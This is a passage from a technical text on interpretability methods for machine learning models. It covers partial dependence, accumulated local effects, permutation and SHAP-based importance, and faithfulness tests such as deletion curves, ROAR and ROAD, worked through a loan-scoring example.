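In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues varied the data in simulations to look for causes of the gaps. The gaps grew when the groups had different feature distributions, when the relation between features and outcome differed between groups, and when the data left out relevant features. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. Changing the explanation method may therefore not be enough to close a gap.

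An analyst can detect the problem by computing the surrogate's error for each group. In the loan example, fitting a separate surrogate for each applicant type eliminates the error, because the score is linear within each type. With real data, a small group may have too few cases for a reliable fit, in which case its explanation should have a wider margin of error.

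## Explaining the whole model

A lender that has to describe its loan model to a regulator needs something shorter than one explanation per applicant. What it should compute depends on the regulator's question, which might be how the score changes with the length of the loan, how much the model relies on that feature, or whether a simpler model could stand in for the original. The answers can seem to contradict each other, as when one standard measure shows that the length of the loan has no effect and another ranks it among the two most important features.

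### How the output changes with a feature

Partial dependence, the curve that Friedman introduced in 2001, sets a feature to the same value v in every case and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n)·Σ f(v, other features of case i)

The sum runs over n cases from the reference data. The analyst repeats the calculation for a grid of values and joins the averages into a curve. In the loan model, the curve for the term is flat at 0.5, and the curve for savings rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

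Individual conditional expectation curves show one line per case instead of an average. For the loan term, the lines rise for businesses and fall for private applicants, an interaction that isn't visible in the flat average curve. With thousands of cases the plot becomes hard to read, which is one reason to use the regional curves described in the previous section.

Both plots change one feature and hold the others fixed, even if the resulting combination never occurs. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, therefore proposed accumulated local effects, which make only small changes to real cases:

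1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals that each contain about the same number of cases. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which applies the method to a survival model, uses 20.
2. For each case, set the feature to the upper edge of the case's own interval and then to the lower edge, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

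As a formula, this is

ALE(v) = Σ (1/nₖ)·Σ [ f(zₖ, other features of case i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other features of case i) ] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v. The inner sum runs over the nₖ cases in interval k, whose edges are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. The method takes two queries per case, however many intervals there are. Partial dependence takes one query per case for every point on the grid, so a 50-point curve needs 25 times as many queries.

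The loan term has only two values, so all applicants fall into one interval. The opposite effects for businesses and private applicants cancel within it, so the accumulated local effect is flat too.

Partial dependence and accumulated local effects can disagree when interacting features are also correlated. Apley gives the example of a model that multiplies two normally distributed features with correlation ρ. Partial dependence is flat for both features, while the accumulated local effect of the first is the parabola ρ·(x₁² − 1). If ρ is positive, x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁, so raising x₁ tends to raise the output when x₁ is positive and lower it when x₁ is negative. Apley doesn't claim that either curve is right, and recommends looking at the joint effect of the two features whenever they interact strongly.

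### How much the model relies on a feature

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is the increase in a model's average error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases. Suppose the true outcomes equal the loan model's scores, so its error starts at zero. Shuffling the term gives an applicant the wrong term half the time. The score then moves by 0.6, for a squared error of 0.36, so the average error rises by 0.18. Shuffling the applicant type has the same effect. Shuffling savings moves the score by 0.2 half the time, so the average error rises by 0.02. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, in general, permutation importance for a perfect predictor under squared error is the average squared change in the output.

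Like other methods that remove one feature at a time, permutation importance counts the interaction twice. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE to divide such joint contributions. For every set of features A, they define

v(A) = error of the average prediction − error when the model has only the features in A

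and calculate Shapley values from v. In the loan model, the term and the applicant type reduce the squared error by 0.09 together but by nothing alone, and savings reduce it by 0.01. The SAGE values are therefore 0.045, 0.045 and 0.01, which add up to the full reduction of 0.10.

The mean absolute SHAP value needs no outcomes. The analyst calculates SHAP values for every case, drops the signs and averages them.

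| Measure | Term | Applicant type | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the partial dependence curve | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| SAGE | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.01 |

All of these results are correct. The first row is zero for the term because opposite effects cancel, so a lender that gave everyone a long loan would see no change in the average score. The SHAP row uses absolute values, so nothing cancels, and it splits the interaction equally. The last two rows measure squared error, which gives large effects more weight. The term is therefore 1.5 times as important as savings by one measure, 4.5 times by another and 9 times by a third. Such a ratio means little without the name of the measure.

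The measures also don't show which features to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against using a global Shapley score as a rule for selecting features. In the loan model, SAGE ranks savings last, but if the lender could keep only one field, savings would be the best choice because neither of the others reduces the error on its own.

### Four rankings from the same SHAP values

Even after choosing SHAP, the analyst has to choose how to summarize the values. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compared four summaries:

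- the mean absolute value, which is the default in the SHAP software
- the range from the lowest value to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of cases in which the feature is among the top three

One model, trained on census data, predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. In a model of mortality risk, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range, so the red cell count probably mattered for just a few unusual patients.

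The researchers first interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools, and all ten relied on the default ranking somewhere in their work. Seven returned for a second study, in which they described a model after seeing the default ranking and again after seeing all four. Most based their first description on a few top features, and the participants became less sure of what the model had learned after seeing all four rankings. Five of the seven used disagreements between the rankings to decide what to investigate. One traced capital gain's high average to outliers. Another became curious about a feature's rank and found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is implausibly low.

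The participants worried about the extra time. Everyone saw the default ranking first, and the study did not test whether their final descriptions were more accurate. It therefore shows that the extra rankings reduced confidence and prompted useful checks, but not that they improved understanding. The differences between the rankings don't depend on the interviews.

### Whether a simple model can stand in

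A global surrogate is a simple model that the analyst fits to the original model's outputs over all the data. The analyst measures its faithfulness by the share of the variation in those outputs that it reproduces. The best linear surrogate for the loan model is 0.5 + 0.1·S, which reproduces 10% of the variation in the scores. A decision tree that splits on the term and then on the applicant type predicts 0.8 or 0.2. It reproduces every decision and 90% of the variation in the scores.

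The usual way of fitting a tree would not find it, though. The algorithm looks for the best single split, so it first splits on savings, because splitting on the term or the applicant type alone does not reduce the error. It then finds no useful second split and may stop at 10%. A poor fit can therefore come from the fitting procedure as well as from a model too complicated to imitate.

Surrogates have the advantage that the analyst can fit them using only real cases. For this reason, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) recommends additive models, which sum one curve per feature. The paper cites work by Tan and colleagues in which such surrogates represented a model's overall behaviour better than combined instance explanations did. An additive surrogate of the loan model would still miss the interaction and reproduce only 10%.

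LIME can also summarize the whole model by showing a few representative cases. Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure calculates LIME explanations for many cases and gives each feature an importance based on its absolute coefficients across them. It then picks cases one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most important features not yet covered. This avoids showing near-duplicates, but it ignores the direction of the features' effects. In the loan model, at any of the narrower widths, every applicant's explanation contains all three features, so a second case adds nothing to the first. A reader might therefore see only a business with a long loan and never learn that long loans hurt private applicants.

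### What goes wrong when features are correlated

Shuffling a column breaks its link with every other column. In the loan data with the copied savings column, D equals S for every real applicant, so a model that adds 0.4·(S − D) to the score leaves their scores unchanged. After shuffling, S and D differ in half the rows, and the permutation importance is 0.50 for S and 0.32 for D, both well above the term's 0.18. The partial dependence curve for S runs from 0 to 1.0 instead of from 0.4 to 0.6. These numbers correctly describe how the model responds to impossible applicants, but they greatly overstate the importance of savings for real ones.

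The same problem occurs in trained models that weren't built to have it. Hooker and colleagues simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When the first two features, both with weight 1, had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them too high in random forests and neural networks.

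A simpler simulation shows why this happens. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was so strongly correlated with x₁ that two corners of the input space, where one variable is high and the other low, contained no training cases. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. A box that covers an empty corner also includes some training cases at its edge, and which cases it includes can depend on x₂. As a result, the average predictions of 100 forests varied with x₂ in the empty corners, and shuffling x₂ made it seem important. The predictions of 100 neural networks agreed near the data but varied widely far from it, which also raised the importance scores.

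Correlated features distort explanations of some models more than others. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with 2,000 cases, the scores of the correlated pair rose in the random forest but stayed close to their values for independent features in the linear model and the neural network. On the Boston housing data, the random forest was the least affected model, and the most affected was a linear regression with interactions, which explained about 92% of the variation in prices on test data. Its permutation importance for the share of land zoned for large lots was about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. Its SHAP values were also distorted. For one house with a predicted price of $6,000, the attribution to the tax rate was $448,000, and one of the altered inputs used to compute it had a predicted price of −$1,000,000.

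An analyst can check for this before trusting a ranking. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for scores that extrapolation may have inflated. A simpler check is to plot the model's predictions for the shuffled data next to its ordinary predictions, which would have revealed the negative house prices.

### What the alternatives repair and what they leave

Accumulated local effects use predictions only near the data. Apley tested how much this helps by fitting a tree with 100 final branches to 200 training cases, in which the outcome was x₁ + x₂² and the two features were nearly equal. The accumulated local effects were close to the true effects, a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂, while partial dependence was very inaccurate at low values. With neural networks trained on 50 noisy versions of the data, accumulated local effects were close to the truth every time, and partial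 dependence was often useless.

Averaging the predictions of real cases near each value of x₁ would also avoid unrealistic inputs, but the curve would mix the effects of x₁ and x₂, because cases with a higher x₁ also have a higher x₂. Accumulated local effects avoid this mixing by comparing predictions for the same case at slightly different values of x₁, with x₂ unchanged.

The method needs steps small enough to be realistic, which a yes-or-no feature doesn't allow. With the copied savings column, it changes S from −1 to +1 while leaving D unchanged, and gives the same inflated rise of 1.0 as partial dependence.

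Conditional permutation replaces a feature's values with ones that fit the other features of the same case. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a common method, which predicts the feature from the others and adds a prediction error taken from another case. The result can still fall outside the possible range, so Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a normal distribution and convert it back afterwards. In the housing regression, this lowered the importance of the zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72. A second method, which uses artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, lowered it only to 54, so the correction depends heavily on how the analyst generates the new values.

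Conditional permutation also measures something different, namely what a feature adds once the model has all the others. With the copied column, S and D each get zero because either can be recovered from the other. Dropping both because of these zeros would lose the information about savings. Shuffling the two columns together gives their joint importance, 0.02. SAGE with the conditional rule gives each column 0.005, although the original loan model never uses D. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that this kind of SAGE gives most features some importance, which makes the list of important features too long to be useful.

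Hooker and colleagues also tried refitting the model without the feature, or with a shuffled version of it. In their simulation, conditional permutation and the refitting methods ranked the features in the same order. On hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high in a random forest's permutation importance, but proved quite unimportant when the model was retrained with temperature shuffled. An analyst choosing features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which the second ranked higher.

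All these alternatives lower the scores of correlated features. In the ten-feature simulation, the conditional importance of each feature in the correlated pair falls from 0.167 to 0.033, though its weight in the formula is still 1. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the lower figure as the true importance. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this underestimation as serious as extrapolation, since a unit change in the feature still moves the output by the same amount. They add up small changes along paths through the data and use the variance of the resulting curves as the score, so opposite effects don't cancel. Their scores ranked features the same way as permutation and Shapley scores when the model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when it didn't.

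The disagreement is about what importance should measure, not how to calculate it. One of the scores that Borgonovo and colleagues built from accumulated local effects gave the correlated pair the same importance as the other features with weight 1. They consider this a failure to reflect the correlation, but it is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard. Zhu and Apley's target is better for finding out how the fitted formula responds, while someone deciding whether to stop collecting a feature needs the conditional target.

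### How certain the result is

Each shuffle gives a slightly different score, so the analyst should shuffle several times and average the scores, but this removes only the noise from shuffling. The score also depends on which cases are in the test data and, if the claim goes beyond one model, on which cases were in the training data.

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, therefore ask analysts to decide what they are explaining. For one fitted model, analysts can compute a confidence interval from the losses on a single test set. A claim about the learning procedure, such as "random forests trained on data like these rely on savings", requires refitting the model on different samples. A claim about the real relation between features and outcome also requires a model close to the best possible one. In the loan example, the fitted model's error rises by 0.18 when we shuffle the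 term, because the model bases its predictions on the false values. A model refitted without the term learns to ignore the applicant type as well, and its error is only 0.09.

Refits use overlapping training sets, so their results are not independent and an ordinary t-test understates the uncertainty. Burk and colleagues use a correction by Nadeau and Bengio that replaces the factor 1/m in the variance of the mean with 1/m + (test cases / training cases), where m is the number of refits. In one design they cite, with 25 refits and a tenth of the data held out each time, this makes the confidence interval almost twice as wide. Testing many features also requires a correction for multiple tests. They suggest limiting the share of false discoveries in exploratory work, and the chance of even one false positive when confirming a hypothesis.

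Intervals for conditional importance are harder to get right. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) explains that standard t-tests are invalid for conditional importance because the variance of the estimate vanishes when a feature adds nothing. In simulations in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs when the features were independent. They did so in only 77% and 70% of runs for two strongly correlated features, and correlation between features is the situation that calls for conditional importance.

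Effect curves also vary from sample to sample. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed model and centred curves, this variation comes only from interactions. In the loan model, savings raise the score by 0.2 in any sample, but if a sample contains 60% businesses, the curve for the term rises by 0.12 instead of staying flat. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of cases for partial dependence and to the number of cases per interval for accumulated local effects, which therefore need more data.

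Analysts have long disagreed about whether to draw these curves from training data or from held-out data. Heiß and colleagues compared the two options on spline models and boosted trees, some deliberately overfitted. Using training data introduced no noticeable extra bias, and curves drawn from a held-out fifth of the cases were often worse because they used fewer cases. For one feature of an overfitted model with 1,250 cases, the variance of the accumulated local effects was 4.66 on the held-out cases and 1.02 on the training data. Averaging the curves from five models, each evaluated on the fifth of the data it hadn't seen, lowered the variance to 0.66. The simulations had few features, so the result may not hold for datasets with very many features. It also doesn't apply to permutation importance, which measures error and so can make features look useful on training data when the model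 has overfitted to them.

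## Testing faithfulness

An explanation with a narrow confidence interval can still describe the model incorrectly. To check, an analyst can compare a surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs, remove the highest-scored features, scramble the model's weights, or try the method on a model whose workings the analyst already knows.

### Scoring a surrogate on fresh inputs

A local surrogate predicts the model's output, so an analyst can test it like any other predictor:

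1. Decide which inputs the surrogate should describe, and draw new ones that played no part in fitting it.
2. Query the model and the surrogate on each input and average the squared differences. Call this average D(surrogate).
3. Do the same for a constant forecast, such as the model's average output, to get D(constant).
4. Calculate the skill, 1 − D(surrogate)/D(constant), both for all the inputs and for those close to the explained case.

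A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, 0 means no improvement on the constant, and a negative value means the constant does better. Skill depends on how much each input counts. The loan model's LIME surrogate at q = 1/9 has a skill of 0.79 over LIME's weighted copies. If all eight applicants count equally, its skill is −1.4, which is worse than guessing 0.5 for everyone.

That surrogate is accurate near the applicant and poor far away. Burger, who proposed the skill measure, found the opposite pattern. He trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 inputs that it rated almost equally likely to belong to either crescent. Around each one, he fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random inputs and tested it on 4,500 others.

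| Distance from the explained input | Share of test inputs | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All test inputs | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The fit gave every random input the same weight, and most of them were far from the input being explained, so the surrogate mainly learned how the model behaves far from that input. An error of 0.109 corresponds to a typical gap of 33 percentage points, which can't be seen from the overall figure. All 50 inputs lay on the network's decision boundary, where it is hardest for a simple surrogate to match the network, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

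In Burger's second experiment, the census test mentioned earlier, about 73% of the altered inputs were impossible, mostly because they had a negative value for capital gains or capital losses. Most people have zero for both, and random noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three-quarters of their copies. Resampling nearby real records produced no impossible inputs.

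Preserving the correlations between features didn't prevent impossible inputs, but it reduced the number of unusual ones. For the radius and perimeter of tumours, which are almost perfectly correlated, it lowered the share of unusual combinations from 66% to 12%.

In the third experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the census data, using LIME's fitting procedure with different samples of altered inputs. He scored each surrogate on 50 real people similar to the person whose prediction it explained. The table compares each sample with a first sample of real records.

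| Sample | Top feature changed | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First sample of real records | – | 0.0064 |
| Second sample of real records | 8% | 0.0064 |
| Every column shuffled | 20% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90% | 0.0172 |

Shuffling changed the top feature for a fifth of the people, while the error hardly changed. Part of that difference is sampling noise, since drawing a new sample changed the top feature in 8% of cases. LIME's own sampler gave different rankings and worse predictions, but it differed from the other samples in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

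Scoring a surrogate can show that it predicts the model's outputs badly, but it cannot show which of two surrogates is more faithful when they predict equally well and rank the features differently. A list of important words or pixels cannot be scored this way because it makes no predictions.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion and insertion tests from the RISE paper work for any ranking of features, not only for saliency maps. Deletion removes features starting with the highest-scored, and insertion restores them in the same order.

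Take the business with savings that asks for a long loan, and average over the possible values of each removed feature. Removing the term, the applicant type and then savings gives scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Each step covers a third of the features, so the area is

[ (0.9 + 0.6)/2 + (0.6 + 0.6)/2 + (0.6 + 0.5)/2 ] / 3 = 0.633

| Order | Deletion curve | Area (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Area (higher is better) |
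|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term, type, savings | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.667 |
| Term, savings, type | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.600 |
| Savings, term, type | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.633 |

The order "term, savings, type" is the best on deletion and the worst on insertion. Once the term is removed, the applicant type has no effect, so the score falls fastest if savings are removed next. On insertion, the term and the type are needed together to build the score up. The order given by the Shapley values is the best on insertion, but on deletion it does no better than a random order, which averages 0.633 on both tests.

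No order gets the deletion area below 0.6, so an area is informative only when compared with the areas for other orders, including random ones. Neither test measures the size of the attributions either, so multiplying the term's attribution by ten would leave both areas unchanged.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that both curves depend on the replacement values. If the analyst replaces each removed feature with its value for a private person without savings who wants a short loan, the first order gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7, because a short loan suits a private person. Its deletion area is 0.667. The order that starts with savings has a lower area, 0.533, whereas under averaging the first order had the lower area.

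Disagreements like these also occur with real models. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) studied models that outline objects in images and found that insertion ranked the explanation methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broader maps. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, and repeats them with two kinds of replacement. Subtraction gives a single number, but in the loan example it would hide that the second order is the best on one test and the worst on the other.

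### Retraining the model on damaged inputs

A classifier may fail on an image with most of its pixels greyed out because the missing pixels mattered or because it was never trained on such images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the standard network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar inputs.

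Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. A sharper fall means a better ranking.

The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. Those four were ranked last, the worst possible order. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the twelve useless features were gone, which showed that the ranking was wrong.

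Three common gradient-based methods did worse than a random ranking on three sets of photographs. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did far better than random. The study did not test LIME, SHAP or RISE.

ROAR is less reliable when features overlap. With the copied savings column, S would look irrelevant, as it does under conditional permutation, because the retrained model can use D instead. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, and that the retrained model is not the one the method explained. They trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, so ROAR also takes a lot of computation.

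### Hiding the shape of the hole

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues discovered that retraining introduces another error. Suppose a model predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and the analyst greys it out. The retrained model can then predict the side from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

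To measure this leak, they trained a network only on the outlines of the areas removed from images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

To fix this, they make the removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each get 1/12. This gives one equation per missing pixel, and they solve all the equations together.

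They then checked whether eight explanation methods ranked the same when the most important pixels were removed first as when the least important were. When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The new filling also made retraining almost unnecessary, because rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. The version without retraining, which they call ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds per method instead of more than an hour and needs only queries to the model.

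A correlation of 0.61 still leaves considerable disagreement. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found another fault in ROAR, its bias towards blurry saliency maps. They altered maps with operations that use neither the model nor the data, so the altered maps cannot contain more information about the model, yet ROAR scores often improved. They found the same pattern in ROAD, so in both tests a smooth map can score better than a speckled one without being more faithful.

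### Preparing the model for missing parts

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoid the leak by training without the explanations. They continue training a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, so that it can handle missing parts. To test an explanation, they remove a random selection of the highest-scored parts, never removing more of the input than they did in training. They can use the same copy to test every explanation method.

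To check the test itself, they took a good explanation method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its output with noise. More noise should mean a worse score, so they knew the right order in advance. The table shows how well each test recovered that order on two sets of photographs when removing the most important pixels. A value of 1 means the order was exactly right, and −1 means it was exactly reversed. SmoothGrad-Squared is one of the two methods that did well in ROAR.

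| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no extra training | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked pure noise above the intact explanation. F-Fidelity did much better, though its ranking was still imperfect. Much of the gain comes from partial removal, which did as well as F-Fidelity in three of the four columns without extra training. When the tests kept the most important pixels and removed others, all four recovered the correct order.

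Recovering this order is fairly easy, because real explanation methods differ in subtler ways than in how much noise they contain. F-Fidelity also tests a retrained copy of the model, which may rely on different features from the original. An outside auditor usually can't train a copy, so the remaining options are plain removal, random partial removal and ROAD.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the scrambling test that later researchers applied to object detectors. Adebayo's team scrambled a network's weights all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which should also change the maps.

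*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same map whether the network had learned from correct labels or random ones. But maps that looked alike differed on some numerical measures of similarity, so the result can depend on how the analyst compares them. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists three such measures, including rank correlation and structural similarity.

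Later work showed that a method can fail the tests for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that the original tests ignored the sign of the attributions, and that one method, Integrated Gradients, passes when the sign is included. In the loan model, if we change the coefficient of T·B from 0.3 to −0.3, the term's Shapley value for our applicant changes from 0.15 to −0.15. Without the signs, the explanation looks the same, although the term now has the opposite effect.

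The test result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that had failed the original test, passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network.

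Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that generated a random map from the network's weights would pass, since new weights would give a new map. Methods that only query the model pass easily, as the detector tests showed, so for them the test mainly catches programming errors.

### Planting a known reason

An analyst who builds the reason into a model or its training data knows what a faithful explanation should contain:

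1. Write a model with a known formula, or add an artificial cue to the training data, such as a coloured dot beside every fire hydrant.
2. If the model learned from data, confirm that it uses the cue by adding and removing it on new inputs.
3. Run the explanation method with the settings intended for the real model.
4. Check whether the cue gets a high score, and whether it gets a low one from a model trained without it.

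The second step matters because a model may not use a planted cue, or may combine it with others. With a hand-written formula, there is no doubt about how the model uses its inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this kind of test on the model 10·x₁ − 10·x₂, for which LIME gave coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1. In a plausible explanation of a real model, this error would have gone unnoticed.

Planted cues are usually small, separate and strong, so a method that finds one, such as a coloured dot, may still miss a reason that is spread over the whole image or depends on several features. The test is more useful if the planted cue resembles the reason the model is suspected of using. A lender worried about interactions, for example, could plant a product such as T·B.

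Researchers can also test the faithfulness scores themselves on models whose reasons are known. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. They treated the pixels that the tree checked for each prediction as the perfect explanation. The table shows three scores that they expected to equal 1.

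| Score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Two of the scores fell sharply on textured backgrounds, where a blacked-out patch stands out more. This suggests that off-distribution inputs caused much of the error. A fourth score should have been zero but was far from zero on both sets.

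Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the scores is reliable enough for real use, but their standard may be too strict. They weighted each pixel by how well it had split the training data, which may not match its effect on a single prediction. A perfect explanation can also get an imperfect score, as with the deletion area of 0.6 for our loan applicant.

### Do the tests agree?

Early benchmarks ranked explanation methods against each other. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) describes OpenXAI, which offered 22 measures, seven explanation methods and artificial data with known answers, and published leaderboards for six tabular datasets. A leaderboard helps in choosing a method only if different measures of the same property give similar rankings.

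In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) examined this with LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 measures on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects described by points in space). The table shows how four of these methods ranked on images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst), on four measures of faithfulness. Occlusion is the sliding-window method, and LRP Attention is a model-specific method for transformers.

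| Method | Region Perturbation | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Attention | 1 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 15 | 8 | 10 |
| Kernel SHAP | 17 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| LIME | 16 | 17 | 10 | 9 |

LRP Attention ranked first on two measures and last on another, so a researcher could make it look good or bad by choosing the measure. For four of the 17 methods, including occlusion, the measures agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. Klein and colleagues therefore report the spread of a method's ranks as well as the average.

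In LATEC, LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images but the best of 14 methods on point clouds. Klein and colleagues note that its results on images depend heavily on how the analyst divides the image into patches. A low rank is therefore evidence about LIME with particular settings on a particular kind of data.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the choice of replacement can matter within a single test. They explained a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They hid parts of each scan in four ways. The table gives some of the deletion areas, where lower is better. Attention masking makes the transformer ignore the hidden parts, so it requires access to the model's internals.

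| Ranking of image parts | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods were barely distinguishable from a random ranking. The researchers had set "black" far below any value in the scans, so hiding almost anything probably disrupted the model. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat random. The top two methods also switched order depending on the replacement, but by less than the margin of error. The study gives stronger evidence that an unsuitable replacement can make useful explanations look worthless. It covers only one model, which had 57% accuracy, and no query-only methods.

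### When the test repeats the method

A high faithfulness score means less if the explanation method and the test perform the same calculation. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation, a form of leave-one-out for tables, replaces each feature in turn with its mean and measures the change in output. One of the paper's tests, Faithfulness Estimate, also alters features and checks whether the changes in output match the attributions.

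Feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1.00, out of a maximum of 1. Its average for each group of predictions ranged from 0.79 to 0.99, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the shared procedure inflated feature ablation's score. On Selectivity, which removes features cumulatively as a deletion test does, the three methods' averages were within 0.05 of each other in every group. LIME and Kernel SHAP used only 200 altered copies for datasets with an average of 93 features, which may also have lowered their scores on the first test.

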